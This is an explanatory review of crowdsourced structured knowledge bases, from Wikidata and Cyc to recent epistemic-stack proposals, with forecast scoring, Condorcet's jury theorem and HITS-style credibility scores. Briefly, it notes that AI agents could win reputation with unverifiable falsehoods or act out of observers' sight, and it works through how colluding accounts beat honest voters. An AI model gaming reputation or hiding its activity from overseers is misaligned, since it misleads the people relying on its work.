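# Crowdsourced Structured Knowledge Bases for Collective Reasoning and AI Safety

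## What a crowdsourced knowledge base is and what it is meant to improve

A crowdsourced structured knowledge base is a shared collection of facts, claims, arguments or forecasts that both people and software can search. "Crowdsourced" means that the entries come from a large and mostly open group of contributors, often volunteers. "Structured" means that every entry has the same fields, so a program can find, compare and combine entries without interpreting free prose. The most familiar relative is Wikipedia, which anyone can edit, although its articles are mostly prose with some structured parts.

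Supporters of crowdsourced knowledge bases hope that a good one will help a group form more accurate beliefs and make better decisions. Some also hope it will help with AI safety, the work of preventing AI systems from causing serious harm. Researchers, companies and governments might argue about AI more carefully if they could see each claim next to its evidence, and AI systems might make fewer errors if they could look up facts that people had checked.

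### The main forms

A Wikipedia article is the loosest kind of entry. It has a title, running text, footnotes, links and usually a box of key figures. This form suits human readers and attracts contributors. *Wikipedia at 25* (Seets, Lieb and Smith, 2026) reports that in December 2025 Wikipedia had over 66 million articles in 342 languages and more than 600,000 active users (people with an account who had made an edit in the previous 30 days). Articles suit software less well. Vrandečić and Krötzsch (2014) pointed out in *Wikidata* that the English and Italian articles on Rome and the English article "Cities in Italy" all gave different population figures for the city.

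Wikidata, Wikipedia's sister project for data, is an attempt to solve that problem. It keeps one entry on Rome for all languages and stores facts about the city as triples. A triple has a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Rome, population, 2,777,979). Wikidata calls these parts the item, property and value, according to the glossary in Library Carpentry's *Reference*, a teaching text for librarians. Contributors can add context to a triple with qualifiers and references. In an example from Vrandečić and Krötzsch, a population figure of 2,651,040 has the qualifiers "as of 2010" and "estimation" and a reference to Istat, Italy's statistics institute. The reference gives the figure's provenance, or where it came from. An entry can include conflicting figures from different sources, and contributors can mark a statement as preferred or deprecated. References are optional, and in August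 2014 about 54% of Wikidata's 43 million statements had one.

An argument map breaks a dispute into single claims and links each claim to those that support or oppose it. Suppose residents disagree over whether Rome should close its historic centre to private cars. One node might hold the claim "Closing the centre would cut air pollution", with a "supports" link to the proposal. Another node, "Drivers would take longer routes around the centre", would have an "opposes" link to the first. Because the text of the claim, the kind of link and its target are fixed parts of the map, a program can list every claim that nobody has replied to, which is tedious to do with a long comment thread.

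Forecasters answer a forecast question by giving a probability for an outcome that will be known later. For example, "Will Istat report a population above 2.8 million for Rome on 1 January 2030?" is usable because it specifies the source, the threshold and the date, which leaves little to argue about afterwards. The entry consists of the question, the rule for settling it, and a dated probability from each forecaster.

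An incident record describes a harm that has occurred or nearly did. The AI Incident Database is a public collection of harms involving AI systems. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out the fields of a record: a title, a date, a description of about 500 characters, the developer, the deployer (whoever put the system to use), the harmed party and the systems involved. Incident 10, a typical case on the database's *enterprise ai systems* page, is dated 14 August 2014, with Kronos as developer, Starbucks as deployer and Starbucks employees as the harmed party. The allegation is that Kronos's scheduling algorithm, and the way managers used it, made employees' schedules and finances less stable. The record is based on nine reports. In the guide's terms, a report is a source document such as a news article, while an incident is the editors'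 own short account of the event, so a tenth article about the same event would be added as a tenth report rather than a second incident.

What counts as a correct entry depends on the kind of knowledge base. Editors of the AI Incident Database record published allegations and do not rule on every factual claim, so an incident record is correct if it faithfully states what the sources allege. Similarly, Vrandečić and Krötzsch wrote that Wikidata holds no "true population of Rome", only the population as some body published it in some year. Events show whether a forecast was correct. Many claims in an argument map have no such outside check, and people may dispute the links between claims as well as the claims themselves.

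### From Cyc to the 2025 call for a new resource

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat began the Cyc project in 1984 to write down the common sense people take for granted, in a logical language from which a computer could draw conclusions. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) describes the working method. A specialist would take a sentence about leading a horse into a barn while its head was still wet, notice that every reader knows whose head is wet, and extract the unstated facts that horses have heads and barns do not. The specialist then generalised each fact as far as it would safely go (animals have heads), wrote it in logic and checked it by hand. Four decades and 2,000 person-years of this work produced tens of millions of entries. Taken alone, Cyc's experience counts against crowdsourcing. Lenat and Marcus report that larger teams generally got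 less done in total, because coherence suffered and reporting chains grew longer.

Cyc had little influence outside the company that owned it. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) describes its reception as lukewarm and suggests that this may be because the system was closed. The company released a free portion, OpenCyc, but Vrandečić and Krötzsch note that the public could not edit it.

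Later projects let the public contribute. Open Mind Common Sense, which started at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1999, gathered over a million English facts from more than 15,000 contributors. Wikipedia followed on 15 January 2001 and Wikidata in October 2012. Wikidata has over 120 million items, according to Wikimedia Deutschland's *Wikidata & Wikibase*. Forecasting platforms, websites where many people post probabilities for the same questions, spread in the 2010s.

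These projects avoided Cyc's staffing problem partly by asking less of each contributor. An entry in Cyc can express what one government wants another to fear about a third, but writing it takes training in logic, whereas a Wikidata contributor fills in a form. A small crowd can also produce many entries by using bots. In early 2014, according to Vrandečić and Krötzsch, contributors' bots made about 90% of the edits to Wikidata. Seets and colleagues give a starker example from Wikipedia. The edition in Cebuano, a language of the southern Philippines, has the second-largest number of articles of any language but relatively few active users, because a linguist's program writes articles for it.

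Some AI researchers want a knowledge base that is as expressive as Cyc and as open as Wikidata. *A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US* (2019) called for an "Open Knowledge Network" that anyone could contribute to and companies of any size could use. *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues, 2025) reports on a workshop where over 50 researchers discussed what such a resource should look like. It defines the resource as a body of curated knowledge that people can examine and verify. According to the paper, Wikidata mostly covers relations among particular people, places and organisations, and triples are an awkward way to express general knowledge. Biomedicine, for instance, needs a way to express that a drug raises a gene's activity in one context and lowers it in another. Cyc was an attempt to fill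 that gap, but its owners restrict access. The participants wanted an open-source collection of knowledge modules, run by a nonprofit foundation, that an engineer could install as easily as a software library. Each piece of knowledge would have its provenance and context attached.

The agreement at the workshop is weaker support than it may look, because the participants had gathered to plan such a resource. Chaudhri and colleagues concede that neural networks and simpler databases have made great progress on many of the tasks Lenat wanted Cyc for, including machine translation and information retrieval. They also say that the field has not conclusively answered Lenat's 1995 question of how far a user could get with something simpler that lacked common sense. Their stronger argument is that people can inspect a curated entry and trace its source, which they cannot readily do with what a language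 model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, has learned from its training text.

### How researchers measure collective judgement

Collective judgement here means the belief or decision a group reaches. The simplest measure of it is accuracy, the share of questions the group answers correctly. Unlike accuracy, calibration takes into account how sure the group was. For example, when a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen.

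The usual score for probability forecasts is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For N yes-or-no questions it is

BS = (1/N) × Σ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²

where fᵢ is the forecast probability for question i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Suppose that Anna gives three events probabilities of 90%, 70% and 20%, and only the first event happens. Her squared errors are (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 and (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04, and their mean is 0.18. Ben leans the same way as Anna on every question but is always certain, and says 100%, 100% and 0%. His squared errors are 0, 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.33. Both leaned the right way on two questions out of three, so accuracy cannot separate them; the Brier score penalises Ben for his misplaced certainty. Someone who answered 50% every time would have scored 0.25 and beaten him. (Brier's original formula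 sums the errors over both outcomes, which doubles all these numbers, so scores from two studies are comparable only if both use the same version.)

Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes the probability is p and reports q has an expected score of p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which is lowest when q equals p. The score also depends on how well forecasts distinguish events that happen from those that don't, which calibration doesn't measure. If three events out of ten happen, a forecaster who says 30% every time is perfectly calibrated but gives no indication of which three to expect. That forecaster scores 0.21, while one who says 90% for the three events that happen and 10% for the other seven scores 0.01.

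The Brier score is much less useful for very rare events. If a disaster doesn't happen, forecasts of 1% and 0.1% score 0.0001 and 0.000001. That gap is far too small to show who judged better, even though one forecaster thought the disaster ten times as likely as the other did. This matters for AI safety, where much of the worry is about severe events with few or no precedents.

Many questions of policy and ethics have no known answer to check against, so researchers ask raters to score the written reasoning, for instance on whether it deals with opposing evidence, preferably without telling them which tool the writer used. These scores are weaker evidence than checking answers directly, because a tool that prompts people to list objections may raise their scores for listing objections without changing their decisions. To compare studies that use different scales, researchers often report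 a standardised effect size, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual scores). An effect of 0.5 means the averages differ by half a standard deviation.

### The steps from contribution to safety

For a knowledge base to make AI safer, people must contribute to it, and the entries must be correct. Decision makers or AI systems must then use the entries and make better judgements as a result. Finally, those better judgements must make AI development safer.

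For the Starbucks record to make a difference, someone has to submit the news reports, and editors have to describe the event fairly. A company that plans to buy scheduling software has to look up the record and choose or configure the software differently because of what it finds. That change then has to give workers steadier hours than they would otherwise have had. The stated purpose of the AI Incident Database is an outcome of this kind, in which researchers and developers can learn from past harms and avoid repeating them.

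Moderate doubts about each step add up to a large doubt about the whole. If, for illustration, each of the five steps had an 80% chance of holding given that the earlier ones held, the chance of all five holding would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Wikipedia would be well worth having even if it did nothing for AI safety, and the same can be true of other knowledge bases. Chaudhri and colleagues propose to evaluate a knowledge resource by the quality of its modules, the community it fosters and what it makes possible in AI. Those tests cover correctness, contribution and use by AI systems, but the judgement of human users and the effect on safety need separate evidence.

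| Step | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| People contribute | Incentive theory; field experiments on contributors; case reports of projects that grew or stalled |
| The entries are correct | Theory of when pooled votes find the truth; studies of errors in Wikipedia and Wikidata; results from systems that check contributions by vote or by machine |
| Decision makers or AI systems use them | Observation of readers and of citations; case reports; tests of AI systems that look things up before answering |
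| Judgements improve | Controlled experiments on groups; forecasts scored against events; tests of AI systems with and without the store |
| AI development becomes safer | Case reports of projects built for AI safety; documented changes by developers or regulators; trends in repeated incidents |

Design proposals cover all of these steps but test none of them, since they only describe how a system should work. Controlled experiments give the clearest evidence of cause because participants are randomly assigned to use the tool, but a short laboratory task may be a poor guide to years of voluntary use. Observational studies of Wikipedia cover real, long-term use, but people who consult a source may differ in other ways from people who do not. The effect on safety is the hardest to establish because an accident that did not happen leaves no record. An investigator would have to show that a developer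 consulted an entry, changed a system because of it, and thereby prevented harm.

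## Proposals for a shared store of claims that people and AI both use

Since at least 2003, people have been designing knowledge bases for a crowd to write and a computer to reason with. The designs differ mostly in who does the tedious work of entering claims and how the system determines which claims to accept. Early designers relied on volunteers to enter claims and an algorithm to evaluate them. In recent designs, language models enter most of the claims, and some designers no longer want a single official score for each claim.

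### Rules from thousands of volunteers

*Building Large Knowledge Bases by Mass Collaboration* (2003), by the computer scientists Matthew Richardson and Pedro Domingos, proposed having thousands of volunteers contribute to a knowledge base simultaneously over the internet. Projects like Cyc were built by hand, which was slow and costly, and machine learning at the time could acquire only knowledge of limited depth and breadth.

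They thought a design had to meet five requirements for this to work. The knowledge must be good enough to rely on (quality), and the system must handle contradictions between contributors (consistency). Contributors must supply what users need (relevance) and have a reason to take part (motivation). The algorithms must keep working as the store grows (scalability).

Contradictions are a serious problem for a computer that reasons by strict logic. In classical logic a contradiction implies every statement, so one careless volunteer could in principle make the whole store useless. Richardson and Domingos avoid this by treating contributed rules as uncertain evidence and combining them by probability. Suppose a printer produces faint pages a week after its owner changed the toner. One volunteer has contributed the rule "if pages are faint, the toner is low", and another "if the toner is new,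 it is not low". Under strict logic, the toner is both low and not low. A probabilistic system weighs the rules against each other. In a much simplified version, low toner starts with even odds, the first rule multiplies those odds by 4, and the second divides them by 10. The result is odds of 0.4 to 1, or a probability of about 29%, so the user should probably look for another fault. Machine learning estimates how much weight each piece of knowledge deserves. The reasoning is "first-order", meaning that rules can contain variables, so a volunteer can write one rule for all printers instead of one for each machine.

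Richardson's doctoral thesis, *Learning and Inference in Collective Knowledge Bases*, describes how the weights and the subject matter would stay up to date. Users ask questions, the system answers them from the contributors' knowledge, and it uses feedback on the answers to evaluate that knowledge. The system also shows contributors which knowledge it used and what may be missing, so that they can write about what people are asking.

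Richardson and Domingos built enough of this to test it on artificial knowledge bases and in a pilot study on printer troubleshooting. Printer repair suits this design because users find out within minutes whether the advice worked. Someone who asks whether a new AI system is safe to release may wait years for the answer, and until then the knowledge base has no feedback for estimating whose rules are reliable.

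*CoBayes* (Kasneci, Van Gael and colleagues, 2011) applies a similar idea to triples that software extracted from the web. Users vote on whether a triple is true, and the system combines their votes with rules of deduction. For example, if Trastevere is in Rome and Rome is in Italy, then Trastevere is in Italy, so a vote on any of these statements is also evidence about the others. The method is meant for voters whose areas of expertise aren't known in advance.

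### Questions, votes and reputation

*Crowdsourced knowledge base*, a series of posts on the discussion forum LessWrong first published elsewhere in 2018 and 2023, proposes a system that requires less work from contributors than writing rules does. The system is modeled on question-and-answer websites such as Stack Overflow, where users post answers and vote them up or down. Here, a question is a path to one feature of one thing, such as "HP ProBook 430 G1 > Screen > Resolution", and the answer is its value, "1366×768". The author acknowledges that the interface resembles Wikidata's. The main differences are that users vote on every entry and that the system turns their votes into a probability that the entry is correct.

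The intended contents are also more mundane than an encyclopedia's. The post *Knowledge Base 7* argues for including "long-tail" knowledge, facts too specific for Wikipedia but still useful to somebody, such as details of a person's own car or the food they eat. It proposes crowdsourcing these facts because there are far too many for any staff to enter.

Everyday facts have exceptions, so each answer can have a quantifier that sets its scope. The default is "commonsense all", which makes "4" a correct answer to how many wheels a passenger car has, even though a few cars have three. Contributors can add unusual cases as separate answers marked "exception". A strict "all" means that no other compatible answer is possible. "Some" suits an answer about the screen of a notebook computer whose maker offered several different screens. Contributors can also use brackets to limit an answer, for instance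 to machines sold in Europe.

When voters disagree, the dissenter should give an argument, preferably in the form of another entry in the store. People can then vote on the argument just as they vote on anything else, and can support or attack it with further entries. The series illustrates this with a dispute over the notebook's screen:

1. George and James, who both have good records, vote for 1366×768. The system puts the answer at 99%.
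2. Harry votes against it. He has found a manufacturer's web page that gives 1920×1080 as the only resolution, so he adds the page to the store as a source about this notebook and cites it as his argument. The answer falls to 60%.
3. The system notifies George and James. George opens the page, sees that it describes a different model, and votes against the entry that links the page to this notebook. That entry falls to 55%, and the answer rises to 75%.
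4. The system notifies Harry, who sees his mistake and votes against his own entry. It falls to 0%, and the answer returns to 99%.

Everything is now as it was, except that Harry has lost some credibility for adding a false entry. Votes from credible users make an entry more credible, and users gain or lose credibility depending on whether other credible voters judge the entries they backed to be correct. The author compares the scheme to HITS, an algorithm for ranking web pages, whose mathematics belongs to the theory of pooled votes. *Knowledge Base 6*, another of the posts, connects the method with the consensus theory of truth, which holds that a claim is true if people would agree on it in an ideal discussion guided only by reason and evidence.

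The percentages are illustrative and don't come from a working system. The dispute is also easy to settle, because a web page has the answer, one person reads it, and Harry is honest. Depending on how the system treats a withdrawn vote, he might have lost less credibility by keeping quiet and leaving his entry at 55%. A dispute over whether some training method makes an AI model deceptive would have no such page, and the people best placed to judge it might work for the company that uses the method.

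### The argument that a readable store makes AI safer

The series also proposes that AI systems learn and act within the store, by analogy with living things. A child learns by being immersed in the physical world, where the absence of pain is a sign that it is surviving. An AI agent could instead be immersed in an "information space", where it reads and writes entries and judges those of others. Its goal would be to answer questions correctly, and its reputation would signal how well it was doing, as pain does for the child. Agents would copy the methods of those with the best reputations, so better ways of reasoning would spread. Human intelligence would lead at first, but AI would take on more of the work over time.

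The author infers that AI systems using the store would be safer because people can read its entries and could therefore see what the systems were doing. Humans and AI systems would use the store in the same way and correct each other's mistakes. The author also hypothesizes that the voting process tends to settle on the truth, and regards this as both necessary and sufficient for the idea to succeed.

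This argument has two gaps. First, an agent earns reputation by giving answers that voters accept. When voters can check the answers, as with a screen resolution, these are mostly the correct ones. But a plausible falsehood earns as much reputation as the truth when voters can't check it, and people often most need an AI system's help with questions whose answers they can't check. Second, a person can read everything an agent writes in the store without knowing why the agent wrote it or what the agent does elsewhere. The argument is therefore strongest for an AI system whose only job is to add checkable facts.

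In a more modest variant, AI agents maintain a public encyclopedia while people watch the editing. Many people ask the same questions, so it would be more efficient for a powerful model to answer each one once, in public, than for a weaker model to answer it separately for every user. Unusual activity could also serve as a warning. If agents suddenly made hundreds of edits to a page about self-replicating nanotechnology, someone could investigate. This variant depends less on readability, since the warning is useful even if no one trusts the page, but it would not detect an agent that did its research elsewhere.

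### Language models as clerks

Both of the older crowdsourcing designs need people to enter their knowledge in a fixed form, which few people enjoy. Language models can read an ordinary article, split it into single claims and look up the sources it cites. *Design Sketches* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation concerned with the transition to advanced AI, describes five tools that would use this ability. One would extend the social network X's system of user-written notes on misleading posts to the whole internet. Another would highlight manipulative rhetoric as people read, and a third would test AI models for bias, flattery and poor calibration. The remaining two, provenance tracing and reliability tracking, come closest to a shared store of claims.

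Provenance tracing would let a reader tap a claim in a news story and see the chain of citations behind it, down to the original data. Software would break each document into claims and label each one as new or borrowed, and as fact or opinion. It would then follow the citations, and their citations in turn, and infer likely links the writer left out. An algorithm would score the sources along the chain and check for conflicts of interest and for groups of sources that only cite one another. The results would go into public databases where people could endorse or dispute each link. An AI answer without sources would count as a weak source, which would give AI companies a reason to make their systems' answers traceable.

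Reliability tracking applies the same method to people and organisations. The software would collect a public figure's past statements, sort them into factual claims, predictions and promises, and check the claims against primary sources, the predictions against events, and the promises against the person's actions. Ratings would be specific to each topic, so a technology executive might rate well on chip design and badly on release dates. Forethought lists several difficulties, with its best guess at an answer to each. A vague statement could get the average score of its plausible readings. Users could choose which sources to trust on controversial subjects. The tool could also record who says interesting things and who deletes old posts, to stop people from making only safe statements or deleting their failed predictions. The rated people might sue, and those with bad ratings would have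 a strong incentive to attack the tool or set up a rival one.

The cost estimates below assume AI prices from December 2025. AI companies usually charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word.

| Task | Assumptions | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Write a note on one tweet | About 1,000 tokens from a high-quality model | $0.01 to $0.10 |
| Check the rhetoric in one hour's reading | 30 pages of 20 sentences, with five model calls per sentence and 1,000 tokens per call, or 3 million tokens in all | At least $1, perhaps tens or hundreds of dollars |
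| Assess one person's track record | Hundreds to tens of thousands of claims, each needing thousands of tokens or more | From cents to hundreds of dollars |

These are rough guesses, and Forethought says even the figure of 1,000 tokens for a tweet could be several times too high or too low. Still, they make a good economic case for sharing. At the prices assumed for tweets, checking a page of 20 sentences would cost between $1 and $10, which is far too much for one reader. If 10,000 readers shared a single check through a public store, it would cost at most a tenth of a cent each. With private chatbots, each reader would pay the full price for every check.

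Forethought concedes that most people won't seek out such tools. It suggests that platforms could build them in, or that experts could use them on everyone's behalf, much as forecasters use weather satellites that the public never consults directly. The larger benefit would come from a change in how speakers behave. If lies are easy to detect and damage the speaker's reputation, fewer people will tell them, and a society may settle into a "high-honesty equilibrium" where honesty is usually the best policy. It would then be harder to gain power by manipulating people, and easier to notice which activities risked a catastrophe. Fact-checking ought to have some of this effect already, so the argument depends on whether easier and more widespread checking would have a much bigger one, and nobody has tested that. Forethought also warns that AI could make matters much worse.

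### The epistemic stack

*A Knowledge Commons for the 21st Century* was written by people who worked on the subject at the Future of Life Foundation (FLF), which funds tools of this kind. It proposes a "full epistemic stack" with three layers. "Epistemic" means to do with knowledge, and a "full stack", in software, is every layer of technology that a product needs. The question of whether eggs are bad for the heart can illustrate what each layer does.

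The ingestion layer would gather studies and news stories and record where each came from, who wrote it and when. The structure layer would link them. Some links would lead from a claim back to its evidence, for example from a headline to a paper and from the paper to its data. Others would connect a claim to replies, such as a later study that found no effect. In the assessment layer, readers would decide what to believe. Using the same records, one reader might ignore every study that egg producers had paid for, while another might count only randomised trials.

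The proposal would keep assessment out of the shared store and leave it to the applications that people build on top. It argues that some earlier systems failed to grow because they were too rigid. They required explicit probabilities or applied fixed rules regardless of context, which is not how people reason, and people distrusted systems that weighed things differently than they did. It is easier to agree on the state of a debate (who holds which position, the best case for it and its biggest weakness) than on who is right. *Crowdsourced knowledge base* takes the opposite approach, with a single credibility score for each entry as the main product.

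Because this design leaves trust to the application, a company or government that wants a single answer has to choose an application first, which may only move the argument to which application to use. According to the proposal, a cult could probably build its own version of the stack, though with some inconvenience, but shared records would still help wherever people were arguing in reasonably good faith. It also suggests that institutions like public libraries could each look after the records for a subject, or that anyone could contribute, in which case the assessment layer would have to filter out the rubbish.

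### Readers' objections

One reader of the LessWrong series pointed out that someone could open many false accounts, build up credibility on dull subjects and then use it on a disputed one. If the store became as important as Wikipedia, political campaigns and governments would try this. The author replied that a store useful in 99% of cases would be enough, and that the remaining 1% could wait until the store was popular enough for it to be a problem. Linking accounts to bank accounts or to European countries' electronic identity cards would make false accounts harder to create. The reader thought these measures were good but somewhat intrusive.

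The reply is reasonable for laptop screens, but the same reader had said that one of the best uses of such a store would be on subjects full of controversy and special interests. AI safety is one of those subjects, so it falls in the 1%. Identity checks also don't stop anyone from paying real people to vote. Scoring credibility separately for each subject would help with part of the problem, because a good record on laptops would then carry no weight on elections.

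People might settle a controversial question by publishing the whole chain of inference, ideally as a Bayesian network, a graph of linked probabilities into which readers could put their own starting beliefs. A second reader worried that this openness would also show dishonest people which facts to fake. In the discussion of the epistemic stack, the reply on fakes was that identifying important genuine items is more practical than detecting false ones. Reputations for honesty should be hard to counterfeit, and cryptography can prove who produced a recording. This approach protects documents and recordings better than interpretations, since a study can be misleading even when its author is genuine.

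A third reader worried about money, writing that interests with a lot of capital try to shape public opinion and that projects to improve public reasoning have usually ended up serving a political agenda. When someone asked whether an open ledger of what everyone had staked on each position would help, the reader thought not, because much of knowledge consists of explanations and concepts, which a ledger can't mark true or false. A reader of Forethought's newsletter made the related point that once AI can produce claims in bulk, what matters is who controls the systems that filter and rank them. The stack proposal offers a partial answer, which is that if the record only ever grows, an attempt to bury an argument becomes another entry for others to see. But it acknowledges that bias can return in summaries and assessments of the record, which are what most people would read.

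The critic who raised the problem of capture also objected to Wikipedia's reliance on "reliable sources". Wikipedia's editors aim to summarise these sources, so when the sources are biased, the article takes on their bias by design. The stack proposal also lists editorial bias among the limits of encyclopedias. Its design lets readers choose different sources, as does Forethought's suggestion for controversial subjects. Readers can then avoid the editors' bias, but they may replace it with their own.

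Critics and designers agree that getting people to use these systems would be difficult. One reader predicted that nearly everyone would keep scrolling through TikTok even if a better social network existed, and the reply was that distribution is the main difficulty.

### What people have built so far

Of the newer designs, the LessWrong series is the furthest from working. Its author believed that only a full implementation could test the idea, and asked readers to build one or prove that it would fail. More of what Forethought described already existed by December 2025. Bots were writing some of the notes on X, and there were early versions of reliability tracking and of software for assessing rhetoric. No complete system for tracing provenance existed. Forethought saw no obvious technical barrier to one, but thought that errors might accumulate when one model's output became the next one's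 input, and that the system might be of little use until it was large.

In June 2026, Sourbut and Jacobson's *Lab Leaks, Black Holes, and Eggs* announced a competition to continue work on the epistemic stack, with about $200,000 in prizes from FLF for AI-assisted methods of building reliable knowledge bases. Entrants could submit a single component rather than a complete system. The three test cases were the origin of COVID-19, the fear that the Large Hadron Collider might create a dangerous black hole, and the health effects of eggs. Physicists consider the black hole question settled, so the task there is to find out what their conclusion that the collider is safe depends on. In the egg case, much of the difficulty is deciding which questions to ask.

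The COVID-19 case also tests the hope that explicit reasoning will lead people to agree. In early 2024 Saar Wilf, founder of the analysis company Rootclaim, and Peter Miller held a $100,000 debate on whether the virus came from a laboratory. After more than 15 hours of argument, two expert judges decided in favour of a natural origin. Yet in six independent Bayesian analyses of the same evidence, the highest result was about 10²³ times the lowest. Writing down the probabilities showed the disagreement but did not reduce it. Rootclaim also complained that the format favoured the debater who had memorised more, a problem that a searchable store might solve.

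By October 2026 FLF had announced awards of more than $200,000. Judges chose the winners by their own assessment of whether an entry would help someone reason better, so a prize is a sign of promise rather than evidence of a measured effect on users. Lewis (2026), in *$5,000 and other good things I got from FLF's Epistack contest*, describes one of the smaller winners, HowTruthful, an argument-mapping website where each statement has its own page and users rate its truthfulness from 1 to 5. Lewis had refused to add AI to the site, believing that people should make the final judgement about what is true, but reconsidered because the contest separated structure from assessment. Lewis now lets an AI agent do the tedious work of turning essays and YouTube videos into linked statements under a person's supervision, and leaves all the rating to people.

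The judges disagreed about the site's sparse design and wanted "a bit more meat on the backend" so that many people could use it together. At the time, the entry worked only with opinions stored on a user's own device. Paying subscribers can now publish a whole tree of arguments with one click. Other people who click a rating on a published statement create their own opinion, which they can change without affecting anyone else's.

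## Theory: when pooling many votes finds the truth

A knowledge base that scores its entries by vote relies on many fallible people being right as a group. The oldest mathematical support for the idea that they can be is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, published in 1785. Much later theory examines what happens when the theorem's assumptions fail, as they usually do when strangers vote online.

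### Condorcet's jury theorem

Suppose that n people vote on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Each person is right with the same probability p, which is above one half. Their errors are independent, so learning that one voter was wrong tells you nothing about the next. For an odd number of voters, the chance that the majority is right is

P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2,

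where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k voters are right. Condorcet's theorem states that P rises with n and approaches 1. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of three is right 65% of the time, a majority of 11 about 75%, and a majority of 101 about 98%. The share of correct votes stays close to 60% in a large group, and chance alone rarely pushes it below half. The same arithmetic works against voters who are right only 40% of the time, since a majority of 101 of them is right about 2% of the time.

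Most entries in a knowledge base will never get 101 votes, but the winner's lead matters more than the total. If the two answers start out equally likely and the winner leads by d votes, *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the chance that the winner is correct as 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵈ). For voters who are right 60% of the time, a 51–50 result is only 60% likely to be correct, no better than one person's opinion. A 3–0 result and a 52–49 result are both 77% likely to be correct.

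### Errors that voters share

Secret voting doesn't make errors independent. People who never communicate can still read the same misleading report or learn the same faulty method. Suppose that on one question in five, every voter relies on the same wrong source. The group gets all of those questions wrong, so its accuracy cannot pass 80% however many people vote. If the voters are independent and right 60% of the time on the other questions, a majority of 101 voters gets 98% of those right, which is about 78% of all the questions. A million voters would get 80% of all the questions right.

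A misleading source can make a large group wrong even if it fools only slightly more than half the voters. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that as a group grows, its chance of error approaches the probability that shared circumstances push the average voter's accuracy below 50%. Suppose voters are right 75% of the time on four questions in five, but a misleading web page reduces this to 45% on the fifth. One voter is right 69% of the time overall. A group of 101 is right about 83% of the time, because it still sometimes gets the fifth question right by chance. As the group grows further, that chance approaches zero and the group's overall accuracy falls toward 80%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) concludes that a group can at best be as good as the facts its members share, and regards the promise of near-certainty in large groups as untenable.

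A little copying can break the guarantee. In a standard model, each voter copies an "opinion leader" with probability π and otherwise decides alone. Suppose 200 of 1,200 voters copy the leader, and the other 1,000 decide alone and are right 60% of the time. When the leader is wrong, 600 people vote for the right answer, and 400 independent voters plus the 200 copiers vote for the wrong one, so the vote is tied. With any more copying, a large group is right only when its leader is. Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, shows that the guarantee holds when π < Δ/(1 + Δ), where Δ is the voters' average margin in favour of the right answer, here 60% − 40% = 0.2. Karge also shows that if the leader is as accurate as everyone else, the correlation between two votes is π². In this example, the guarantee fails once the correlation reaches 1/36, which is less than 3% and would be hard to detect in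 a real set of votes.

Replacing human voters with language models doesn't avoid the problem of correlated errors. *Odds Law* calculates that at a correlation of 0.1, the vote share among a thousand voters is only about as steady as among ten independent ones. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) reports correlations between openly downloadable models from different families. For the middle 90% of those correlations, pooling votes from an unlimited number of models that are each right 80% of the time would still leave an error rate between 4% and 18%, compared with 20% for a single model.

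### Credibility scores by mutual reinforcement

Voters also differ in ability, and giving them equal votes can make a group less accurate than its best member. If an expert who is right 90% of the time votes with two people who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right only 79% of the time. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) argues that if we know nothing about the voters, we should think it very unlikely that a large majority will find the truth. The chances become good if votes are given weights that correlate with the voters' competence.

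A crowdsourced store has to get such weights from somewhere. Singleton and Booth (2022), in *Towards an axiomatic approach to truth discovery*, describe the difficulty: whether to believe a claim depends on how trustworthy its sources are, and that depends on whether their claims are believable. The LessWrong proposal for a store of everyday facts deals with this circle by analogy with HITS, an algorithm from Kleinberg's *Authoritative Sources in a Hyperlinked Environment*. Kleinberg wanted to find the best web pages on a topic. A good "authority" is a page that many good "hubs" link to, and a good hub links to many good authorities. In a knowledge base, voters are the hubs and entries are the authorities. Everyone starts with a score of 1, and the computer repeats three steps:

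1. An entry's score becomes the sum of the scores of the voters who backed it.
2. A voter's score becomes the sum of the scores of the entries they backed.
3. The computer rescales the entries' scores so that their squares add up to 1, and does the same for the voters.

Kleinberg proved that the scores converge under a mild technical condition. The votes form a table A, with a row for each voter, a column for each entry and a 1 wherever a voter backed an entry. The entries' final scores are the principal eigenvector of AᵀA, so another round of the first two steps would only multiply them all by the same constant. In Kleinberg's experiments, the top results stabilized within 20 rounds.

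A small example shows which voters benefit. Ten honest people check five true entries. Each person checks and backs a different pair, which covers all ten possible pairs and gives every true entry four votes. Three colluders write four false entries, and each of them backs all four, so every false entry has three votes. These are the scores before rescaling, which doesn't change their proportions:

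| Round | Each true entry | Each false entry | Each honest voter | Each colluder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 8 | 12 |
| 2 | 32 | 36 | 64 | 144 |
| 3 | 256 | 432 | 512 | 1,728 |
| Final, rescaled | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.58 |

The true entries lead after one round, when the score is a count of votes. After that, their scores multiply by 8 in each round (two entries per voter times four voters per entry), while the false entries' scores multiply by 12. By the tenth round, a true entry has about 3% of a false entry's score. The colluders win despite being outnumbered because they all vote for the same entries. One person could also win alone by voting for nine invented entries, whose scores would multiply by 9 (1 × 9) in each round, so checking that every account belongs to a real person would not prevent this attack.

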